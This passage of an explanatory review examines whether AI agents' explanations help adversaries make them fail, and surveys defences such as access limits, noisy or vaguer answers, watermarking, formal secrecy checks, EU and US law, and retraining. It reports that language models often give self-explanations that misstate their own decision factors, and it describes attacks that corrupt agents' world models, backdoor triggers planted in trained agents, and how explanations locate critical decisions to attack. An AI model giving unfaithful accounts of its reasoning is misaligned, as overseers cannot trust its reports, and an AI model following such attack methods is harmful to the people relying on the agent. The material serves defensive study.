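*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models produce counterfactuals about their own predictions. The researchers asked seven models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so they could ask a model about every possible combination (1,600 to 1,936 per task) and map exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model how to change a case so that it would give the other answer, and checked its answer to the altered case in a new conversation.

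When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked, but when it had to alter a house so that o3 would predict a high price, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, only 15% were the closest possible.

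An adversary may not mind a change that is larger than necessary, but anyone could guess that a model will predict a high price for a mansion. A baseline attacker doesn't know where the model's answer changes, and the models were bad at locating this point. An adversary who relied on the models' smallest changes in the income task would have failed nearly two times out of three. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactual reasoning.

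Larger models seem to be better at finding a change that alters their own output, which is one part of giving a counterfactual explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between general ability and performance, but they also measured whether each change was the smallest possible, which is hard to establish for free text.

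Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make an explanation look better while making it less accurate. When they had the model first identify the evidence for its answer, its edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that human readers had marked, but they changed the model's answer less often. An adversary who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

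### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can get the boundary wrong and still give a reader information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another language model, the observer, saw one case and the tested model's answer, for example that a patient has heart disease. It then predicted the tested model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics.

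If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An observer whose accuracy improves from 80% to 86% has a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. This resembles the comparison with a baseline attacker, but measures accuracy instead of harm. Explanations from each of the 18 models improved accuracy, with gains from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

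The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This second model had no information about how the first had reached its decision.

| Family of the tested model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
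| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues stress that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the difference was small, and that matters more for the threat. A baseline attacker can ask any good language model why the agent probably acted as it did, and in these tests that would have provided around nine-tenths of the benefit of the agent's own explanations. The difference might be larger for an agent that behaves unusually, since the tests covered familiar subjects such as income and illness.

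Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, where the average gain was 6%, and most with diabetes, where it was 43%.

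Explanations may help a capable adversary less than these figures suggest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had a weaker and a stronger language model predict how other models would answer yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. Human participants also predicted better with explanations.

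Newer models still leave out important factors in their explanations. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and named three of the 18 facts about the client as the biggest influences on the choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to a very different value and counted how often the choice changed. In 57.6% of responses, a fact the model had left out mattered more than at least one of the three it had named.

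The researchers also tested how often a single fact, with the other 17 hidden, was enough to reproduce the choice. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

Even so, the first factor a model lists is a useful clue for an adversary. In a separate comparison on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, changing that factor to a very different value changed the output 61.5% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the third factor. An adversary might not be able to make such a large change, and smaller changes had less effect.

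### Stated decisions and stated reasons

An agent that acts over many steps often writes down its reasoning as it goes. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined whether language-model agents act on this reasoning when they play poker. The agents almost always carried out the decision they had written down, contradicting it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

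The agents' decisions followed less reliably from their reasons. In further games, Wang had the agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, and a rule that compares the two. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the share at 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it only matched the other player's bet, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Wang counted 218 errors of this kind, 99.5% of which were too cautious. Instructing the agents to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

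An adversary who sees the written decision before the agent acts therefore knows its next move almost for certain. An adversary who has only learned the agent's rule from past explanations will sometimes expect a raise when the agent doesn't make one. The agent's caution is regular enough to exploit, but an adversary would discover it by watching the agent play, because the explanations give only the rule that the agent sometimes fails to follow.

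### When a true reason isn't enough

Even a true explanation can be a poor guide to changing a decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), language models explained why a set of rules had refused a request, such as one for access to a document or for a US welfare benefit. One invented family could not get public housing because its assets exceeded $100,000 and because it owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B correctly named the assets as the reason. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

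Suppose a refusal has k independent reasons, each of which is a set of facts Rᵢ, and the explanation cites the set of facts C. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every reason for the refusal. Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and checked this condition with a program that encoded the exact rules. When a refusal had several reasons, the five most capable models met the condition in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest models in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the average for the most capable models fell to 84%.

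An explanation can meet the condition and cite the right facts but still recommend the wrong change. When three of the smaller models had to specify exactly what the applicant should change, their advice worked as written in only 17% to 21% of cases.

The rules made these decisions, so the results don't show how accurately a language model can describe its own behaviour. But an adversary who wants to change an agent's choice has the same problem as the family. If the coffee robot avoids the lobby both because the floor is wet and because the lobby closes at night, making the floor look dry won't change its choice.

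The models could also read the rules, an advantage they lack when they explain themselves, because no comparable text describes everything a language model has learned in training. Without the text of the rules, the share of Gemma-4-31B's explanations that met the condition fell from 97% to 58%.

Most models gave more complete explanations when asked for every reason. Arunkumar V warns that a complete list of reasons for denying access can also help an adversary probe the policy. This is a problem for any rule about how to explain refusals.

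### Reading an agent's simulations and corrupting them

Some agents use a world model to predict the outcomes of their actions before they act. An adversary who could read these predictions would get outcome explanations, including some for harmful actions the agent had considered and rejected. An adversary could also corrupt the predictions so that a harmful action looks safe to the agent. This is a different kind of attack because it doesn't require the adversary to learn anything from the agent's reasoning.

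*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies corruption in agents that try out computer commands in a text-based world model before running them on a real machine. It assumes an attacker who can influence the agent's input. In some test categories, the world model's predictions were wrong up to 95% of the time, though not every wrong prediction would lead to harm. The researchers think developers can fix some of the causes but others are fundamental. For example, no model can predict for every program how long it will run, and a single prediction can't cover all the possible results of a random process.

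In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who trains a world model, tampers with it and distributes it for others to use. They tested the attack on simulated robots and other control tasks, without language models. The agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance until a particular object appeared in view. The world model's corrupted predictions then steered them towards an action the attacker had chosen, and could keep doing so after the object was gone.

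The attacker in *False Prophets* exploits the limits of text-based world models, and the attacker in *TrojanWorld* builds in a weakness during training. Neither needs an explanation from the agent, so neither study is evidence that adversaries can learn how to cause failures from an agent's what-if reasoning. As Imgrund and colleagues note, earlier research has shown that text an agent reads while working can redirect it. A baseline attacker may therefore already be able to do a lot of harm to a language-model agent.

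The prediction errors described in *False Prophets* affect what an adversary could learn by reading such predictions, because if a world model wrongly predicts what a command would do, an outcome explanation based on that prediction is also false. An adversary who can predict the real machine's behavior better than the world model can could look for harmful commands that the agent wrongly predicts to be safe. This attack would work only if nobody checks the agent's actions independently of its own predictions, and neither study tested it.

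## Can explanations be limited without becoming useless to honest users?

A provider can limit who may ask for explanations, how many they get and how much each one reveals. In experiments on stopping people from copying credit models, some limits had little effect on honest users. Those experiments did not test whether limits stop an adversary from making an agent fail. Preventing such failures is probably harder, because copying a model takes many answers, while an adversary may need only one fact about one decision.

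### Who may ask, and how often

The simplest limit is to give different people different explanations. Developers and safety auditors could ask about any alternative, clinicians could ask about their own patients, and passers-by would learn only where a robot is heading. This helps protect a robot in a corridor from strangers, but it does much less for an insulin controller, because the people with access to it also have the best reasons to receive explanations.

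Computer security has a similar problem with access control, the rules that determine who may open a file or enter a room. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) considers how to help users who are refused access. Permission may depend on circumstances that change unpredictably, such as the temperature of a room, so a bare refusal leaves the user guessing, but a full explanation could disclose a confidential policy. The paper's framework, Know, represents the policy as a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order that ends in "allow" or "deny". Each path to "allow" is a way to get access. A second set of rules, the meta-policy, determines which information the system may disclose, and cost functions help the system select useful advice from that information.

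Know works with written rules. The developers of a neural-network agent have no such rules to consult, so they can't easily decide in advance which facts to protect. If they don't know that the coffee robot relies on the yellow warning sign, they can't mark that fact as secret.

Limiting the number of questions slows down an adversary who has to search for critical decisions. In the earlier example, the agent has 20 decisions, 2 of them critical, and the adversary can force one bad action. Suppose each question reveals the largest value gap at one decision, and the adversary picks decisions to ask about at random. If they find a critical one, they attack it and cause a loss of 50. Otherwise they attack one of the decisions they haven't asked about.

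| Questions allowed | Chance of finding a critical decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 45% | 26.5 |
| 10 | 76% | 40.7 |
| 19 | 100% | 50 |

Limiting each account to five questions roughly halves the loss. But the limit does nothing against an adversary who already suspects which decision matters and asks only about that one, and an adversary with four accounts gets 20 questions. An honest user investigating an accident may need far more than five answers.

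A provider could also watch for suspicious patterns, such as a user who asks only about harmful alternatives, but most of the people flagged would probably be innocent. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an adversary, and the detector flags 90% of adversaries and 1% of honest users. Among 10,000 users, it will flag about 100 honest people and, on average, 0.9 adversaries. A carer who worries about an overdose asks much the same questions as someone who wants to cause one. A flag is therefore a good reason to have a person review the case, but not to cut the user off.

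### Vaguer answers

Exact thresholds are useful to an adversary who wants to change an agent's choice. The robot that leads the memory exercise could explain that the user was too frustrated to continue, without giving any numbers. A caregiver would lose little, but an engineer who suspects that the threshold is too low would need the number.

Giving a range is a compromise between giving an exact number and giving none. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a set of slides on joint work with Piotr Mardziel, Michael Hicks and Mudhakar Srivatsa, bases the width of the range on how certain the reader is allowed to become. Under one example rule, nobody may know the exact amount of a bank transaction with more than 0.01% certainty. If all amounts in the range are equally likely, the range must contain at least 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000 values, or $100 in one-cent steps. A limit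 of 0.005% for the account balance requires a range of $200.

Such a limit has to apply to all the answers a person receives, taken together. Someone who learns that a threshold lies between $1,400 and $2,000, and later that it lies between $1,000 and $1,500, can work out that it lies between $1,400 and $1,500. Two people can do the same by comparing the answers they received, and the provider may never find out.

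Another option is to generate counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of randomness to hide details of the underlying data. In *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) object that this earlier proposal changes the explanations so drastically that they become less useful.

Adding random noise to explanations can hurt honest users more than adversaries. Suppose the bank with the secret income threshold of $41,200 would normally quote $41,300, but adds noise with a standard deviation of $2,000. About 48% of applicants who reach exactly the income they were quoted will be refused again. An adversary who can type any income into the form can add $5,000 to the quote and be refused only about 0.5% of the time. The adversary could also ask 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about $200, unless the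 bank always returns the same noisy answer to the same question. Noise protects better when a large change is hard to make or easy to notice, as it may be for someone who has to rearrange a robot's surroundings.

### Leaving out the worse outcomes

An adversary needs to know which alternatives end badly, so a system could refuse to give downward counterfactuals, which describe worse outcomes. The insulin method already leaves them out because it looks only for better courses of treatment, though not for security. But without them, a user who asks why the walking robot turned left would not learn about the hole.

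A system that answers most questions but refuses to discuss the most dangerous alternatives also reveals, through its refusals, which two of the 20 decisions are critical. To avoid this, it would have to treat all answers about worse alternatives alike, for example by confirming that an alternative is worse without indicating how much worse. The user would then learn that the agent had a reason for its choice, but not whether that choice avoided a disaster or saved a second. Naming the kind of danger would help the user more, but it would also give an adversary a hint.

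If the system recommends actions instead of answering questions, it has no questions about harm to refuse. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, examine whether recommendations can replace fuller explanations. Their example is a car insurer whose customers can lower their premiums by changing their profiles, perhaps by taking a defensive driving course. A customer with profile x₀ wants a profile x that minimises

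g(x) + c(x₀, x),

where g is the insurer's pricing model and c is the cost of the change. If the insurer explains its prices with a simplified model f, the customer uses f in place of g and may lose money. Suppose f implies that a $150 course will save $200, but the true saving is $100. The customer takes the course and is $50 worse off. Vo and colleagues prove that an insurer can rule out such losses for every possible cost only if

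f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change that would lower the true price. In other words, the explanation must never exaggerate a real saving.

Common approximations break this condition. In a simulation with 100 customers and the pricing model g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, each customer received a simple curve that closely matched the model near the customer's position. 49% of the customers ended up worse off after acting on their curve. For a customer at x = 0, the curve is 1 − x², which predicts a price of −3 at x = 2, where the true price is 13.

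A recommendation avoids the problem because it gives one specific change and the exact price that would follow. The customer can judge whether the saving justifies the change and ignore the advice if it doesn't. Vo and colleagues also prove that whenever some other explanation would lead a customer to respond harmlessly, a recommendation could lead to the same response. The proof assumes that customers with the same profile react the same way to the same explanation.

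This is encouraging for providers who want to reveal less, because a reader who only wants to know what to do may need only one good recommendation. A system that chooses its own recommendations also doesn't need to describe a harmful alternative. However, the theory is about readers who want a better outcome for themselves, not saboteurs, and each recommendation still reveals one exact point of the model. Honest readers also lose the ability to check the decision for discrimination or explore a route that suits them better, and the provider can choose recommendations that serve its own interests.

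### True explanations that reveal little

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to protect a model without making its explanations vague or false. Their models are sets of readable rules. A bank using such a model, for example, refuses any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. If the rule is "income below $5,000", quoting it reveals that the model refuses everyone with an income that low. Their method, Faithful Defense, adds other conditions that the applicant meets, so the explanation might become "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This is still true, since the model refuses everyone who fits the longer description, but it covers fewer people.

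The method chooses the added conditions A to

minimise support(R ∪ A), subject to |A| ≤ l,

where R is the set of conditions in the real rule, the support is the number of people in the data who meet all the conditions, and l is the largest number of conditions the method may add. If 1,000 people have an income below $5,000 but only 30 of them also meet the added conditions, the explanation reveals the model's decision for 30 people instead of 1,000. Finding the best conditions can be slow, so one version of the method adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that excludes the most remaining people. This usually takes less than 0.1 seconds. If an old explanation also fits a new applicant, the system reuses it, so an attacker learns nothing new.

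The researchers tested the method on three credit datasets. Attackers could send up to 2,000 queries, chose them in one of three ways, and trained a copy of the model on the results. On two datasets, the copies usually made more mistakes when attackers received the method's explanations than when they received the full rule or a rule with randomly added conditions. The advantage was less clear on the third. In some tests, attackers who received the method's explanations did hardly any better than attackers who received none, a comparison that most other studies lack. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no method fully protects against a large attack, because enough decisions will reveal a model even without explanations.

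In tests, explanations from Faithful Defense never wrongly implied a refusal for people the model would accept, while those from LIME did so at rates between 3.33% and 19.78%. But accurate explanations also help attackers, who can put them straight into their copies of the model. As a result, when attackers built new queries by slightly changing old ones, Faithful Defense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 queries.

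This protection keeps honest applicants from learning which conditions matter. The explanation correctly predicts the model's decisions, but applicants can't rely on it to work out how to change them. For example, a 20-year-old with a low income might wait until their next birthday, apply again and be refused.

The explanation also gives only one of the rules that may have led to the refusal. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be others. The notice is important because Arunkumar V found that, in six of seven sets of rules about computer access and US benefits, 95% to 100% of the refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by resolving just one. A full list can help an adversary, but Arunkumar V thinks it does more good than harm for benefits, where people who learn only one reason lose time and money on applications that will fail again. Explanations of those decisions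 should name every reason, or at least indicate that more than one applies.

A developer could probably apply Faithful Defense to agents that follow readable rules, such as the behaviour tree in the memory exercise. It would protect the tree from copying better than it would protect any single decision, because the explanation still includes every real condition and its threshold. In the tests with credit models, Faithful Defense hid the real conditions among at most three added ones. An adversary who wants to change one decision could try the conditions one by one.

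### Marking explanations to trace a copy

Guo and colleagues take a different approach, called CFMark, which lets attackers copy the model but helps the owner prove that they did. It adds a small change θ to each counterfactual x. A copy trained on these marked counterfactuals should be more confident about them than about the unmarked originals, so the method looks for changes that make

log f(x + θ) − log f(x)

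large, where f is the copy's output. It also keeps the real model's output nearly the same for both versions, so that the explanation remains valid. In early tests, the marks raised the confidence of innocent models too and led to false accusations. The researchers therefore added a penalty for marks that affect models trained without them.

To check a suspected copy, the owner queries it with pairs of marked and unmarked counterfactuals and tests whether the difference in confidence could be due to chance. The method reached an F1 score of about 0.89, where F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of copies detected, and 1 is perfect. Honest users lose little, because marking reduced the counterfactuals' validity by about 1.3% and worsened their closeness to the original input by about 1.6%.

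Watermarking should help against a competitor who sells a copied credit model, because the original's owner can query the copy like any other customer. But a saboteur can keep the copy on a private computer and use it to search for inputs that make the original fail. The owner would have nothing to query until the damage was done. Watermarking therefore doesn't prevent any step of an attack on an agent, although it might help a later investigation if the police found the copy.

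### Checking that a secret stays secret

A developer may want a system to explain some facts and keep others hidden. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) presents a formal language for expressing both requirements and provides an automatic way to check whether a system meets them.

Their main example is an auction in which the price falls step by step and the first person to bid wins. Bidder 1 should always be able to find out what they could have done differently to win:

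□(loss → ∃X K₁(X caused the loss)).

Here □ means "at every moment", K₁ means "Bidder 1 knows", and X describes Bidder 1's own actions, such as not bidding earlier. Bidder 1 should also never know whether Bidder 2 is placing a bid:

□ ¬K₁(Bidder 2 bids).

A bidder counts as knowing something if it is true in every possible course of the auction that fits what they have seen.

If bidders see only their own bids and the auctioneer, the auction hides who bid, but a loser may not know when they should have bid. If everyone sees every bid, the loser knows, but so does everyone else know who bid. A third version broadcasts a signal when the first bid arrives, without revealing who made it. With three, four or five bidders, this keeps the bidder's identity secret and still lets losers know when they should have bid. It fails with two, because a bidder who hasn't bid knows that the other one has.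 Even with more bidders, the signal shows losers what they could have done but doesn't fully explain how the others' actions led to the loss.

Sometimes the outcome reveals the secret without any explanation. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who loses with rock knows that the opponent chose paper. Finkbeiner and colleagues also tested a variant with a fourth choice, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then can't tell whether the opponent chose paper or the well, which protects the secret but also keeps the player from learning whether scissors or paper would have won. An agent's visible behaviour can also reveal its rules, and limiting explanations won't prevent that.

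For a care robot, a developer could require that the caregiver always learns why an exercise stopped and that a visitor never learns the threshold. The check could then find a leak before anyone uses the robot. The check took at most about 10 seconds for the auctions, and the largest system in the experiments had 4,096 transitions between states. A robot with a camera and a neural network has far more states than that.

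The definition of knowledge also requires certainty. An adversary who is 99% sure of a secret doesn't count as knowing it, so a system can pass the check and still reveal enough for an attack. A limit on how sure the adversary can become, like the one for bank transactions, would be stronger. Bidders 1 and 3 can also work out Bidder 2's move if they share what they see, as the single opponent could in the two-person auction.

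Another possible limit is to explain decisions only after they are final. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a simplified hiring system that does this. In each round, a recruiter chooses the attributes they want while an applicant chooses the attributes to apply with. Applicants who see the recruiter's choice afterwards know why they failed, but they have no more power over the outcome than applicants who never see it, because the recruiter chooses again in the next round. With a robot that has a fixed policy, however, an explanation of an earlier decision still applies when the same situation comes up again, so delay offers lasting protection only if the policy or the situation changes.

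### Is secrecy worth having?

The main objection to all these limits is that secrecy is weak protection. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers assuming that the enemy knows how they work and lacks only the key. The owner of a leaked key can replace it in seconds, but fixing a known weakness in an agent may take months of retraining. Insiders can pass explanations on, and patient observers can learn much of an agent's behaviour just by watching it.

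If a provider shows explanations only to its own staff, it also hides faults from outsiders who would report them. In the Space Invaders study, such explanations helped people with no expertise in machine learning spot the flawed agent.

Limits on explanations can be useful even if attackers can get around them. People attacking a physical robot have few attempts, and each one risks discovery. If the limits force them to watch the robot for months or experiment on it in public, many will give up or be caught.

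Limiting explanations can reduce only the harm they add to what an attacker could do without them. Limits are therefore nearly useless for an agent whose weights and simulator are public, because an attacker can do most of the same harm without explanations.

The value of openness depends on how thoroughly developers use it to repair the agent. In the earlier example of an agent with 20 decisions, an attacker who can force one of them causes an average loss of 5.9 if the explanations are secret and the agent is unrepaired. If openness leads developers to find both critical decisions and reduce their gaps to 1, even a fully informed attacker causes a loss of only 1. But if they repair only one, the informed attacker still causes a loss of 50. Openness is safer in this example only when the repairs are complete, so a sensible provider would give full explanations to outside testers first, and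 to the public only after the serious faults are fixed.

### What the law requires

EU law limits what providers can withhold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Vo and colleagues note that people commonly call this a right to explanation, though legal scholars have disputed whether the GDPR contains one. In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that telling them the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be enough. That would be a counterfactual state explanation, the kind that helps attackers copy credit models.

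Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and rests on the output of certain high-risk systems, including some for credit, recruitment and public benefits. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

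In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not diminish an applicant's right to a specific explanation. They conclude that such explanations must be completely faithful to the model.

European law allows some limits on explanations. The GDPR lets EU and national legislation restrict people's rights for purposes such as public security and crime prevention, and Article 86 of the AI Act leaves room for exceptions in other laws. The Court of Justice has ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. None of these rules gives a provider general permission to refuse an explanation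 because it might help an attacker.

Most of the limits in this section probably don't conflict with these duties, because the rights belong to the person a decision affects and concern only that decision. They don't entitle a stranger to ask an agent unlimited what-if questions. Explanations with added conditions are more doubtful, because a court might not accept a reason that mixes the rule the model applied with conditions it ignored. Many decisions by robots have no legal or similarly significant effect, so these rights would not apply. An insulin controller's doses could seriously affect a patient, but Article 86 would probably not cover them either, because the Act regulates medical devices mainly through product-safety law and not through the list of uses the article refers to.

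## Can the agent be made safe even if its explanations are known?

A developer can keep explanations available and try to make them useless to an adversary by repairing the agent, protecting its sensors or blocking harmful actions. Retraining has removed particular weaknesses from simulated agents, but an adversary can often find others with a new attack. Checks on sensors and actions can also stop unforeseen attacks, unless the checks rely on information the adversary can change.

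### Finding the weaknesses first

Developers can search for harmful alternatives with better access than any reader of explanations. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, describe such a search for agents that play CyberStrike, a strategic game built at MITRE, a US research organisation. They record games and go back to each step. There they alter one number in what the agent perceives, but leave the real situation unchanged. If the agent's action changes enough, they simulate the rest of the game and compare the two endings:

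impact = P(s, o′) − P(s, s),

where s is the true state, o′ is the altered observation and P is some property of the finished game, such as whether the agent won.

This tests for inputs that change the agent's choice while the danger stays in place, which is the combination an adversary needs. It can also measure harms that the reward leaves out. For the coffee robot, P could be the number of people who slip. Ranking the results by impact shows the developer which sensor readings most need protection and when.

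To keep the attacks realistic, Bissey and colleagues require each altered observation to be possible in the game and each change to resemble a sensor fault. The search still takes a lot of computation. Suppose a developer records 1,000 games of 200 steps and tries ten changes at each step, half of which alter the agent's action. That makes a million simulations of about 100 remaining steps each, or 100 million steps. Bissey and colleagues therefore simulate only a sample that still represents important groups of attacks.

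They also allow only one attack per simulated game, because the computation needed to test sequences of attacks grows exponentially. The search can therefore miss a harmless-looking change that leaves the robot at the top of a staircase, where a second change would be disastrous. It will also miss any danger that the simulator doesn't contain.

### What a repair has to change

Once developers know about a harmful alternative, they can retrain the agent, but better performance doesn't necessarily make it safer. Training that only improves the agent's usual choice widens the gap in value between that choice and the harmful one. To narrow the gap, developers have to train the agent to perform better after it takes the harmful alternative.

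Suppose the coffee robot learns to slow down when its wheels slip. It now loses 2 points for time instead of 1 when it crosses the wet lobby, but the chance of a spill falls from 30% to 10%. Q for the lobby rises from 0.3 to 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2, and the gap shrinks from 5.7 to 0.8. An adversary who makes the floor look dry then achieves very little, even with a perfect explanation. This kind of training can't help a robot that has already driven off a staircase, so the staircase needs a barrier.

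Most repairs based on explanations have instead aimed to turn defeats into wins. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one that uses *EDGE* to find the critical steps in games an agent has lost. The researchers replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five of these steps. If the agent won a replay, they saved the actions and the states in which it took them. From then on, the agent used a saved action whenever it met the same state.

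The agents' win rates rose by only 2.8 percentage points in Pong, 2.9 in the running game and 1.2 in a simulated penalty-kick game. When *EDGE* guided an attack instead, random actions at critical steps lowered the win rates by 65, 35 and 43 points. The Pong agent must have been winning at least 65% of its games before the attack, so it had less room to improve than to get worse. It is also harder to find an action that rescues a losing game than to ruin a winning one.

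More searching did not reliably help. In Pong, the gain was 4.8 points with 20 replays per lost game, but only 0.8 with 30. According to the researchers, this is because the same state can occur in games the agent would have won anyway, where the saved action may lose the game. Alternatives that are harmful only in some circumstances are therefore hard to repair, because the agent must tell those circumstances apart.

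Later methods retrain the agent by starting new episodes at the critical states, so it gets more practice there. According to the survey, this easily leads to overfitting, where the agent adapts too closely to the situations it has practised. If the coffee robot always started training at the lobby door with a wet floor ahead, it might learn to turn back every time, and it would then lose at least 3 points per delivery on dry days.

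Cheng and colleagues designed *RICE* (2024) to avoid this. It mixes two sets of starting points,

p × critical states + (1 − p) × normal starting states,

where p is the share of episodes that start at a critical state. It also encourages the agent to explore, so that it doesn't settle for a mediocre policy. The survey presents the method as an improvement, but all three of its authors helped develop *RICE*, so this isn't an independent judgement.

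Liu and Zhu (2025) went further with a training procedure that learns how best to use explanations of an agent's mistakes. Explanations of the agent's general behaviour help shape the reward, and explanations of individual decisions constrain what it may learn. The survey reports that this method is proven to find the best solution and that it outperformed other methods on simulated robots. The survey classes both methods as ways to improve performance, not as defences against attack, so they may not narrow the value gaps an adversary would exploit.

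### Defending against a known attack

*EDGE* has also helped defend an agent against a hostile opponent. In the running game, researchers used a blocking robot trained with the method from *Adversarial Policies*. It had learned to win by falling to the ground, which made the runner fall too. *EDGE* gave these moments the most weight in games the runner lost, but much less in games the runner won, even though the blocker behaved similarly. The researchers concluded that the blocker was distracting the runner, so they hid it from the runner's observations at the critical steps.

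The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points. It rose by 8.5 to 25.4 points when other explanation methods selected the steps. More accurate explanations seem to help both defenders and attackers because both need to know which moments matter. The researchers did not compare this with hiding the blocker at random moments or all the time, so some of the gain might have been possible without an explanation.

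A blocker that knew when the runner couldn't see it might stand in the way. Hiding an input also works only if the agent doesn't need it. If a developer hid the yellow warning sign from the coffee robot, an adversary could no longer exploit the sign, but the robot would lose its only clue that the floor was wet.

Retraining against the opponent has a similar weakness. It worked for Wu and colleagues' agents against the opponent they had practised with, but *Adversarial Policies* reports that repeating the attack on a retrained agent produces a new opponent that can beat it. Developers should therefore attack the agent again after each repair and judge the repair by how hard it is to find a new weakness. Retraining makes old explanations less reliable, but an adversary can ask for new ones if the system stays open.

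*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) deals with weaknesses that an attacker has planted. The attacker trains an agent to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the image or a certain movement by an opponent, and then supplies the agent to a user. *SHINE* first uses *EDGE* to find the critical steps in episodes where the agent failed. At these steps, it hides as many inputs as possible without changing the agent's action. The inputs that remain are probably the trigger.

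The agent then retrains in an environment where the trigger may appear. The new policy π′ should

maximise η̂(π′), subject to |η(π′) − η(π)| ≤ ε,

where π is the old policy, η̂ is the expected return where the trigger may appear, η is the expected return without it, and ε is a small number. In other words, the agent should do as well as possible in the presence of the trigger while its normal performance stays nearly the same.

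| Task | Trigger, before repair | Trigger, ordinary retraining | Trigger, *SHINE* | No trigger, before | No trigger, *SHINE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game, wins | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Sumo wrestling, wins | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Robot race, wins | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| StarCraft team, wins | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
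| Space Invaders, score | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 | 835 |

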